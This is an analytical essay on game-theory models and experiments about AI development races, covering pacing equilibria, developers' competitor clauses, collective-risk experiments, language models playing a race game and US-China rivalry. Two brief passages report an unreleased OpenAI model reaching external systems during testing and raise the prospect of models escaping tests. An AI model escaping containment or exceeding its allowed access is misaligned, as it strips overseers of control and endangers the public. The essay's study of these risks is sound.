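In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two competing firms would voluntarily stop advancing their AI. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The hazard rate depends on the leader's progress and falls to zero once both firms stop, but they keep earning from what they have already built. A firm continues as long as the proportional increase in profit from another step exceeds the hazard that step adds.

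In one example, a firm's market grows at a rate of 0.3 as its technology improves, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, after 1.0 units of time. If a better product also wins customers from the rival, two firms with equally good technology may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, after 3.5 units. Neither goes further, provided that each sees at once when the other stops, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will stop too.

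When detection is slow, the firm that stops first falls behind its rival while the danger continues, so it may be better off never stopping. There are then equilibria in which both firms race until disaster, which is certain to happen eventually.

Trust matters in a similar way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in ruin. When it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or never. High trust makes an endless race between two rational firms very unlikely. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because faster detection also gives each firm more reason to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. At moderate trust, a partial improvement in monitoring can therefore rule out an early stop that a larger improvement would make possible again.

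### Pacing along a safety threshold

In their September 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh replace the crude choice of stopping permanently with a choice of speed. Each of two firms picks a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A year at full speed adds 1 to a firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate that can rise with the leader's distance above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with each unit of its own capability and shrinks at rate β, which is smaller than α, with each unit of its rival's. Both firms discount future profit at rate *r*.

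Start both firms level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace at speed *g*, they run no risk and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). Measured in years of initial profit, this is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they face a hazard λ, here taken as constant. Racing is worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Comparing the two, joint pacing is at least as good when

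λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the growth they give up. With *g* = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, or roughly a 9.5 percent chance of disaster each year. If the hazard grows with the gap, λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.

Below the cutoff, the firms cannot sustain joint pacing, because either can secure at least the racing payoff by racing. So two firms that fully accept a 5 percent yearly chance of ruin would still race. In this model, they care only about their own profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted society's losses.

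Above the cutoff, racing can still be an equilibrium. Take a hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.25 (it has to exceed α − β, which is 0.2). These are A's payoffs if each firm sticks to one policy for ever:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| **A races** | 20 | 5 |

If A expects B to race whatever happens, slowing down would not reduce the danger, because B's capability sets the size of the gap. A would just earn 2.2 instead of 5. Both firms would prefer to earn 6.7 each, but neither can earn that by slowing down alone.

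With fixed policies this is a prisoner's dilemma, because A prefers to race whether B races or paces. Joint pacing is still stable because B can switch to racing. If A races and B immediately does the same, A gets about 5, compared with 20 if B kept pacing and 6.7 if both pace.

A firm with a lead has more influence, because its own capability sets the gap. It can slow down and stay safe until its rival catches up, but it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 here. When the effective hazard is above 0.25 a year, or about a 22 percent yearly chance of disaster, a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Racing everywhere is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. When the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.

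Faster safety progress helps by letting firms go faster without danger and by lowering both cutoffs, which fall to 0.05 and 0.125 at *g* = 0.75.

The model also shows how a slowdown can come too late. If both firms are already above the threshold when they pause, the danger continues until safety catches up. With the numbers in the table, pausing is worth more than racing only if the firms are less than about 0.64 above the threshold, which is equivalent to 0.64 years of full-speed development. A pause from that point would last about 15 months. If the firms were any further above the threshold, they would rather keep racing, even with the same view of the danger.

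All of these rates are illustrative. The model also includes only two firms, both of which know the hazard, and spending on safety does not change how fast it advances. I would put more weight on the order of the three regions than on where their borders lie.

### Hidden capability

Between the two cutoffs, joint pacing depends on firms responding quickly to cheating. Companies don't reveal what they have built until they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of *L* years between building a capability and deploying it. With this lag, a firm that breaks a pacing agreement races undetected for *L* years and gains a permanent lead of (1 − *g*)*L* over its rival.

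With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers as before, their formula for the value of cheating comes to

20 − 15*e*^(−0.05*L*),

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. If the rival sees everything at once, cheating is worth 5, and with a very long lag it approaches 20. It overtakes the 6.7 from honest pacing at a lag of about 2.4 years. The limit is much tighter when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile:

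| Hazard from racing, per year | Longest lag at which joint pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 5 months |
| 0.12 | 11 months |
| 0.15 | 28 months |
| 0.20 | 71 months |

At 0.25 or more, pacing can last with any lag, and below 0.1 it cannot last even with a very short lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

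Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite because the teams in their model learn about each other and then make a single choice. A leader can use the information only to work out how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn about each other and can then respond, which is closer to the situation of companies that release models every few months. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits better near the end of a race, when a final sprint might decide the outcome and nobody would have time to respond.

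The lag model probably understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden model poses no danger until its developer deploys it. If an unreleased model can do harm, for example by escaping from a test, secret racing endangers everyone before any rival could find out.

### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

A developer may hurry because it values later profits less than earlier ones, because others bear part of the danger, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each reason matters in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three companies divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. They start with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that finishes earlier is more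 likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company accepts it. If a common rule bound all three companies, the required reduction would be 0.25 percent, just enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 percent. The contest adds another 7.5 percentage points, because a month's delay also improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize. The total is about 8.3 percent, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

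Removing these pressures has large effects in the model:

| | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each counts all the harm from its own research | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The share of the extra risk due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the harm to others is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes 39 percent, so the average is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and harm to others accounts for the larger share.

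The 7.5 percent is a remainder calculated from other assumptions, though. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and then makes the contest just strong enough for them to choose that split. So the figure is how strong the contest would have to be if companies believed in a 75 percent risk and raced anyway. Companies that put the risk much lower would need far less competitive pressure to make the same choice. If they put it at 25 percent, the total falls from 8.3 percent to 1.7 percent. The calculation therefore can't distinguish fierce competition from disbelief or denial of the risk.

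It is more useful for estimating what one company can achieve alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of their computing power spent on research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. That is a large benefit to the world, but under Gan's formulas the company's own chance of winning drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

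Companies respond to more safety spending by going faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If all three raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, they also raise capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects little change in speed from the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits and sets no speed limit. Adding competitors raises the risk, which would be 53 percent with two companies and 81 percent with four.

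In the model, companies would slow down as much if they published every capability finding immediately as they would under the common rule, because none could get ahead. Gan concedes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

The common rule would nearly halt capability research, giving it 0.06 percent of computing power. The share is this low partly because Gan's model leaves out what companies earn from customers along the way and how those customers benefit. A rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would leave a 47 percent risk. The companies in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its cheating. This is why voluntary pacing fails in his model but can work in Fudenberg and Koh's. Which model is the better guide depends largely on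 how soon developers can see what their rivals are doing.

### Clauses about competitors

Developers have written conditional behaviour of this kind into their own safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards they require. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. The clause drew immediate criticism, Fortune (2025) reported.

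The promise to stay more protective matters because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team undercuts the others' safety a little at a time. A company that kept this promise could lower its safeguards toward a careless rival's level but not below it, so the least careful developer would set the minimum. The condition about overall risk would restrain OpenAI where dangers add up across systems, but hardly at all where one unguarded system is enough to cause the whole disaster.

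OpenAI's clause is a weak deterrent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a slow pace because rivals promptly punish cheating. OpenAI's clause applies only after a release, so a rival's secret training would not trigger it. The clause also permits weaker safeguards when a rival is careless but does not promise stronger ones when rivals are careful.

OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was preparing a new version.

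*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That policy also allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. According to the news site Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, 2026, begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

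Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Amodei both suggested no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. In January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Fudenberg and Koh quote this reply as evidence that firms would slow down if their rivals did.

These statements fit the models well, but a company that wanted to keep going for the money would say the same things. Gan's figures suggest that Anthropic's old promise would have done the world some good even if nobody else had matched it, but that Anthropic could have lost its place in the market by keeping it. Competition and profit are hard to separate as motives here, because a company that loses to a rival also loses the profit.

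At least one company has recently slowed part of its work for its own reasons. An unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was tightening its controls and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In Tan's terms, this danger did not cancel out, because much of the harm from another escape would have fallen on OpenAI itself. The pause covered one training run, but it shows that a developer in a race can still stop work when it would bear much of the harm from an accident.

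## Experiments on cooperation against a shared danger

The models in the last section assume that developers pursue their own payoffs and expect rivals to do the same. Researchers have tested how people behave in similar positions with real money at stake.

### Paying to avoid a common loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave them €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game. Ten groups played each version.

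A fair share of the target was €20. The middle columns show what a player could expect to take home.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | If everyone pays €20 | If nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Only the first row shows a failure of collective action. When the chance of loss was 10 percent, the groups were right not to pay, since on average they kept more by taking the risk. At 50 percent, paying and not paying were worth the same on average. But at 90 percent, paying was worth five times as much as not paying. Everyone knew the target, yet half the groups missed it, most of them narrowly.

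### Why an unknown threshold is worse than an unknown loss

Milinski's students knew exactly how much was enough. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people don't know, using 400 students in Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group total and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

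In other versions, after the players had bought their chips, a spinning wheel set the loss at between €10 and €20, the threshold at between 100 and 200 chips, or both.

| | Average proposal for the group | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold known | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the loss unknown | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the threshold unknown | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
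| Both unknown | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The players' incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each. A tenth player who does the same pays €6, for ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Buying none would save the €6, but the player would lose €0.75 in chip payments and trigger the €15 loss. So each player wants to buy if the others do, which makes this an assurance game. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than a player could save by holding back, so uncertainty about the exact figure hardly matters.

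If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip also pays the buyer €0.05, for a total of €0.20. An expensive chip costs €1, so a self-interested player won't buy one, even though it is worth €2 to the ten players together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The cheap chips can't solve it, because the group has only 100 of them and buying them all would still leave disaster certain.

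Players also kept their promises far more often when they knew the threshold. In that case, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and the two failures in the first row each came from one person who bought far fewer. When players did not know the threshold, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett explains that a known threshold makes promises believable because "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Most of that enforcement is lost when the threshold is unknown.

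The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range *W* chips wide, one more chip within the range is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is more than €1 only if *W* is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found it. No group avoided disaster when the range was 100, 30 or 20 chips wide, but 40 percent of groups did when it was 10 chips wide.

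### Repeated play and a warning halfway

These groups bought their chips only once, whereas companies can watch each other and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used Milinski's ten-round game with 240 people in Australia. Each person started with $40, and groups that contributed less than a threshold amount lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold was $120, but only a 42 percent chance when they knew just that it lay between $0 and $240.

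The lower figure mostly reflects how expensive uncertainty made safety, rather than a breakdown of cooperation. To be certain of safety, a group would have had to pay all $240 it owned. The plan with the best average result for the group was to pay about $107 and accept a 56 percent chance of disaster. The groups paid $101 on average, close to that amount and far above the $11 equilibrium for purely self-interested players. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, by contrast, buying all 200 chips was best for the group, and no group came close to doing so.

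Other groups in the Australian experiment received an unexpected warning after five rounds. When it narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, their chance of avoiding the loss was 38 percent, no better than the 42 percent without a warning. When it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, payments rose clearly and the chance was 61 percent, although with only ten groups in each version, the improvement could be luck. These ten groups paid $124 on average, almost exactly what self-interest predicts. About $2 more from each player would have made them certain to avoid the loss, but only two groups paid enough for that.

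### Which uncertainty AI developers face

Developers do not know how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, or what level of capability would cause it. A developer that thinks disaster unlikely may see no reason to cooperate, like the students in Milinski's bottom row. Doubt about how bad it would be should matter much less if even the smallest plausible loss is worth avoiding.

Among developers who already accept the danger, doubt about the capability level at which it begins is probably the most harmful to cooperation. No test can show how capable a model must be before people lose control of it. The level may differ between kinds of model, and safety research may raise it. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model leaves out this doubt, because its firms know where the danger begins. A danger that grows smoothly has the same effect as an unknown threshold, because each step adds a little risk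 and the developer that takes the step bears only part of that risk.

A large enough loss can outweigh this uncertainty. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and the loss was €15. If the loss had been more than €95, the expensive chips would have been worth buying for a player acting alone, once the group had passed 100. Some AI disasters would be that much worse than the cost of slowing down. But if a company counts only its own losses, the most it can count is everything it has, however much the rest of the world would lose.

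Better measurement would help, but we can't tell from these experiments how precise it would have to be. A range of 10 percent either side of the middle value was too wide for every group in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, but it may have helped the groups in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment. The necessary precision depends on what safety costs and how much each party would lose.

### A laboratory version of the AI race

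In the games described so far, players face a common disaster but win no prize for getting ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, July 2026) adds such a prize. Two players, each representing a company, choose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moves a company forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie share the prize. Unsafe choices also pay more in every round.

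The danger in this game is private, because only a winner, or both players after a tie, can suffer a setback, which wipes out that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback is the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner who chose unsafely half the time has a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

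Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had planned to compare the two higher levels, and behavior at those levels differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between these and the lowest level was about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added the lowest level later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent at the other two levels. After they adjusted for nationality and other traits, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically clear.

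The prize helps explain why players took so many risks even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, which raises a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. But both players have this incentive, and if both choose unsafely in every round, each can expect to earn only about 7 units.

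Players also responded to their rivals' choices. Among players who had just chosen safely, the odds of choosing unsafely next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to 65 percent. The effect was weaker in the analysis that Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs. In that analysis, the chance would rise from 50 to 57 percent, and the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

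The finding in the paper's title is less secure. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would also raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafely to 57 percent. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (*p* = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. In a simpler analysis that does not separate rounds by what the players had just done, players who were ahead chose unsafely slightly more often than those who were behind. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

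The experiment gives some support to the idea that developers match a rival's recklessness, and weaker support to the idea that those who are behind are the most reckless. It can't show how much danger competition adds, because every player had a rival.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported on seven language models playing this game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models.

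These averages combine very different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 played unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while people's play changed much less. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players but only two in Claude Opus 5's races. Changing the instructions to describe the company's executive as the most risk-loving rather than the most cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. Domingos and Han also measured people's appetite for risk before the race, using a choice of gambles, and found that it had almost no relation to how they played.

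A model may choose without weighing the risk. When the researchers questioned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. The other models may understand the game better. Even so, a simulated race between language models is poor evidence about how companies run by people would behave, because the result depends so heavily on the model and the prompt.

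### How far the results carry over

The stakes were tiny, with Domingos and Han's players earning at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. Multiplying every payoff by a billion would leave the calculations above unchanged, but people might not stay as generous. Under an unknown threshold, the Magdeburg students bought 77 chips when purely self-interested players would have been expected to buy none, and most of those chips probably cost them only €0.10 each. Goodwill of that kind would lead to less restraint when restraint costs a company billions, so higher stakes probably make cooperation harder.

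Company boards also differ from students and online workers. Directors answer to investors, who may replace them if they give up a lead, which makes restraint harder. But directors have advisers and more than the two minutes per decision that Domingos and Han allowed, so they should make fewer mistakes about what is in their interest. Cooperation is also easier for them because they know who their rivals are and will deal with them again, while the players in these games were anonymous.

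The experiments make cooperation look easier than it is for AI developers, because the players knew the rules. They knew the size of the prize and the probability of a loss, or at least the range it came from, and in the race game they saw their rival's last move and exact position. Developers have to guess at most of this and can dispute the rest. They may also have to wait longer for any benefit from cooperating. According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, people cooperated less when the reward came weeks later, and less still when it went to future generations. The delay matters less to anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

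Milinski's students and the players in the AI race could not talk to each other, but companies can, within the limits of competition law. Talking should make cooperation easier, especially if some parties start out ahead. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three members of each group had to pay the maximum in the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Those who had paid nothing were then richer, but they went on paying less than the others, and many groups failed. When players could announce what they meant to pay, the richer ones offered to make up the difference, the poorer ones believed them, and far more groups succeeded. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages about mood and prospects improved results by helping cooperative players keep cooperating, though committed free riders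 ignored them.

None of these players could sign a binding contract. The greatest advantage real companies and governments have over them is that they can set a penalty for breaking an agreement, as the ozone treaty did with trade restrictions, instead of relying on fear of a threshold that nobody can locate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with an unknown threshold, suppose each player has agreed to buy all 20 of their chips. A player who skips the ten expensive ones saves €10 and loses €2 on average, a net gain of €8. A €9 fine for buying fewer than 20 would remove the incentive to skip them, if someone could count the chips and collect the fine.

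## Rivalry between states

A government can fine its own companies for breaking an agreement, but nobody can fine the United States or China. Each can punish the other only through steps such as restricting trade or resuming the race. Some people therefore oppose a joint slowdown by American companies, even though they accept that American law could make one possible, because they expect Chinese companies to carry on.

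### The national-lead argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The country that leads in advanced AI will gain decisive military or economic power.
2. A rival state will not slow down, whatever anyone else does.
3. A country can therefore slow down by no more than its lead.

Under Amodei's plan, democracies would slow AI development only as far as their lead over China allows, and would eventually try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his reason: a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei thinks Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, he adds, China could use its lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

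On this view, the size of a lead determines how much progress the leader can give up before its rivals catch up, whether it slows down or stops. If American companies are 12 months ahead and drop to half speed while their rivals keep going at full speed, the gap closes by half a month every month and disappears after 24 months. By then the Americans have given up 12 months of progress. If they stop completely, they give up the same amount, but the lead is gone in 12 months.

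The United States may be able to delay AI development for longer than its lead over rivals. The online essay *America First* suggests that foreign developers may depend on what becomes public through American models, in which case they would slow down if American developers did. If half of a rival's speed came from following the leader, a country with a 12-month lead could delay for 24 months before the rival caught up. The essay calls this speculation and says it should be measured.

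Others, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think that any slowdown helps China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge and that AI companies can regulate themselves. The two camps disagree about the purpose of a lead. If a small lead is enough to deter an attack, a country can use the rest of its lead to work on safety, as Amodei proposes. If every extra month of lead adds to a country's power, using any of it for safety gives up some power, though that might still be worthwhile.

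### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

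Take *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 20 percent. A country can then expect these payoffs:

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 40, each country prefers the baseline if the other keeps to it, which makes it an assurance game. The dividing line is

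*c* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

which comes to 24 here. The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating, before counting the harm.

As in the earlier game in which a single racer causes the whole loss, a larger *c* never makes the baseline the best reply to a rival that accelerates, but it reduces the trust a country needs to keep to the baseline. Keeping to it is better when the chance that the rival will do the same is above 24/*c*, which is 60 percent at *c* = 40 and 10 percent at *c* = 240. The greater the danger, therefore, the surer a country must be of the second premise, that its rival will accelerate, before it races. That chance must be above 40 percent at *c* = 40 and above 90 percent at *c* = 240.

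Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose both promise to keep to the baseline, and each will accelerate permanently once it sees the other cheat. A country then gains from cheating only if AGI arrives before its rival notices. If both paces earn the same until AGI arrives, their formula implies that an agreement can hold even in the first game, with *c* = 10, as long as the chance of AGI arriving before the rival notices is below 10/24, or about 42 percent. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, cheating would have to stay hidden for six rounds to be worthwhile.

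That result is too optimistic because a country in the model gains no lasting advantage from cheating for five rounds, whereas a real developer would keep what it had built. In the model, both governments also have the same estimate of the danger, but a disagreement about it could be enough to make both race, as it was for the two developers earlier.

### How much a lead is worth

The first premise concerns the gap between the value of coming first (*A*) and the value of coming second (*B*). If coming second were worth 80 instead of 20, the shared cost needed to make restraint stable would fall from 24 to 6, so a cost of 10 would be enough. The stability of restraint therefore depends as much on how decisive a lead would be as on how dangerous the technology is.

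Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, asks what a country leading in AI would be ahead in. The United States might have the best model while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones also require minerals, components and people to build them, which a better benchmark score does not provide. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy. If the two countries want different things from AI, each loses less when the other reaches its goal first.

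But Bauschard accepts that a specific gap could be dangerous, for example if a rival could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor counter. A lead of a few months could also grow into a large one. Amodei reports that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

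The same process also makes the systems harder to control, which weakens the national-lead argument. Bauschard points out that Amodei fears AI could escape human control, but when discussing China, Amodei assumes that the state that owns an AI will control it. In RAND's terms, faster progress raises both *A* and *c*, and only the rise in *A* is a reason to race.

### Grace's objection

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people call AI an arms race without checking the payoffs. In her model of an arms race, a side loses 1 by building weapons, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, so each side does better by building whatever the other does. She contrasts this with a "suicide race", in which both sides lose everything if either builds, so neither has a reason to build.

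Her third game lies between them. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both sides lose everything, which is worth 10 to each. Otherwise the arms race goes ahead as before. One side's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not build** | 0 | −10 |
| **Builds** | −1 | −6 |

In one model of two rival states deciding whether to build advanced AI, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and never better if it is above 90 percent. Between those limits, each state does best by doing what the other does. If the loss from destruction is 100 instead of 10, the lower limit falls to about 8 percent and the upper one stays at 90. A larger loss therefore removes the reason to start a race at a much lower level of risk, but doesn't change the level at which a state would refuse to join one.

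Grace says she made these numbers up, and she argues only that nobody should assume the game is an arms race. This seems right, but it doesn't help someone who is sure China will build anyway, because in the middle range that person still builds.

Her other model covers that case. Each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. The rival puts everything into speed. An unsafe AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival is somewhat more likely than one's own side to misuse a safe one. Under Grace's assumptions the best policy is still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because a fairly safe win for the rival is better than an unsafe win for one's own side. The result depends on the rival using the safety work. It also depends on the rival's win being only a little worse than one's own, which Amodei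 denies.

Grace also disputes that states always pursue whatever would give them an edge. Countries with quite different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or genetically modifying people, even without negotiating a treaty, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. These cases are encouraging but fairly easy, because no military thought it would lose a war without these technologies.

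### How precautions look from the other side

When one country arms itself for protection, its neighbour may see preparations for an attack and arm in turn, leaving both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and the standard account is a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. Abraham and colleagues note that the dilemma is especially bad when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI fits this description because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair also finds them for attackers.

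Export controls on AI chips are an example of this rivalry. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and that their advantage in computing power allows them to. By Amodei's reasoning, the controls also serve safety, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown.

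The same policy looks to Beijing like a plan to keep America ahead permanently. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports Chinese experts as saying that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing down have the same aim, which is to contain China's AI development and preserve American technological hegemony. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and obviously suits Beijing, but it identifies a real feature of Amodei's plan, which offers China no point at which it would catch up. By the test in the first section, China's refusal of such an offer is little evidence of whether it would refuse one that left nobody worse off.

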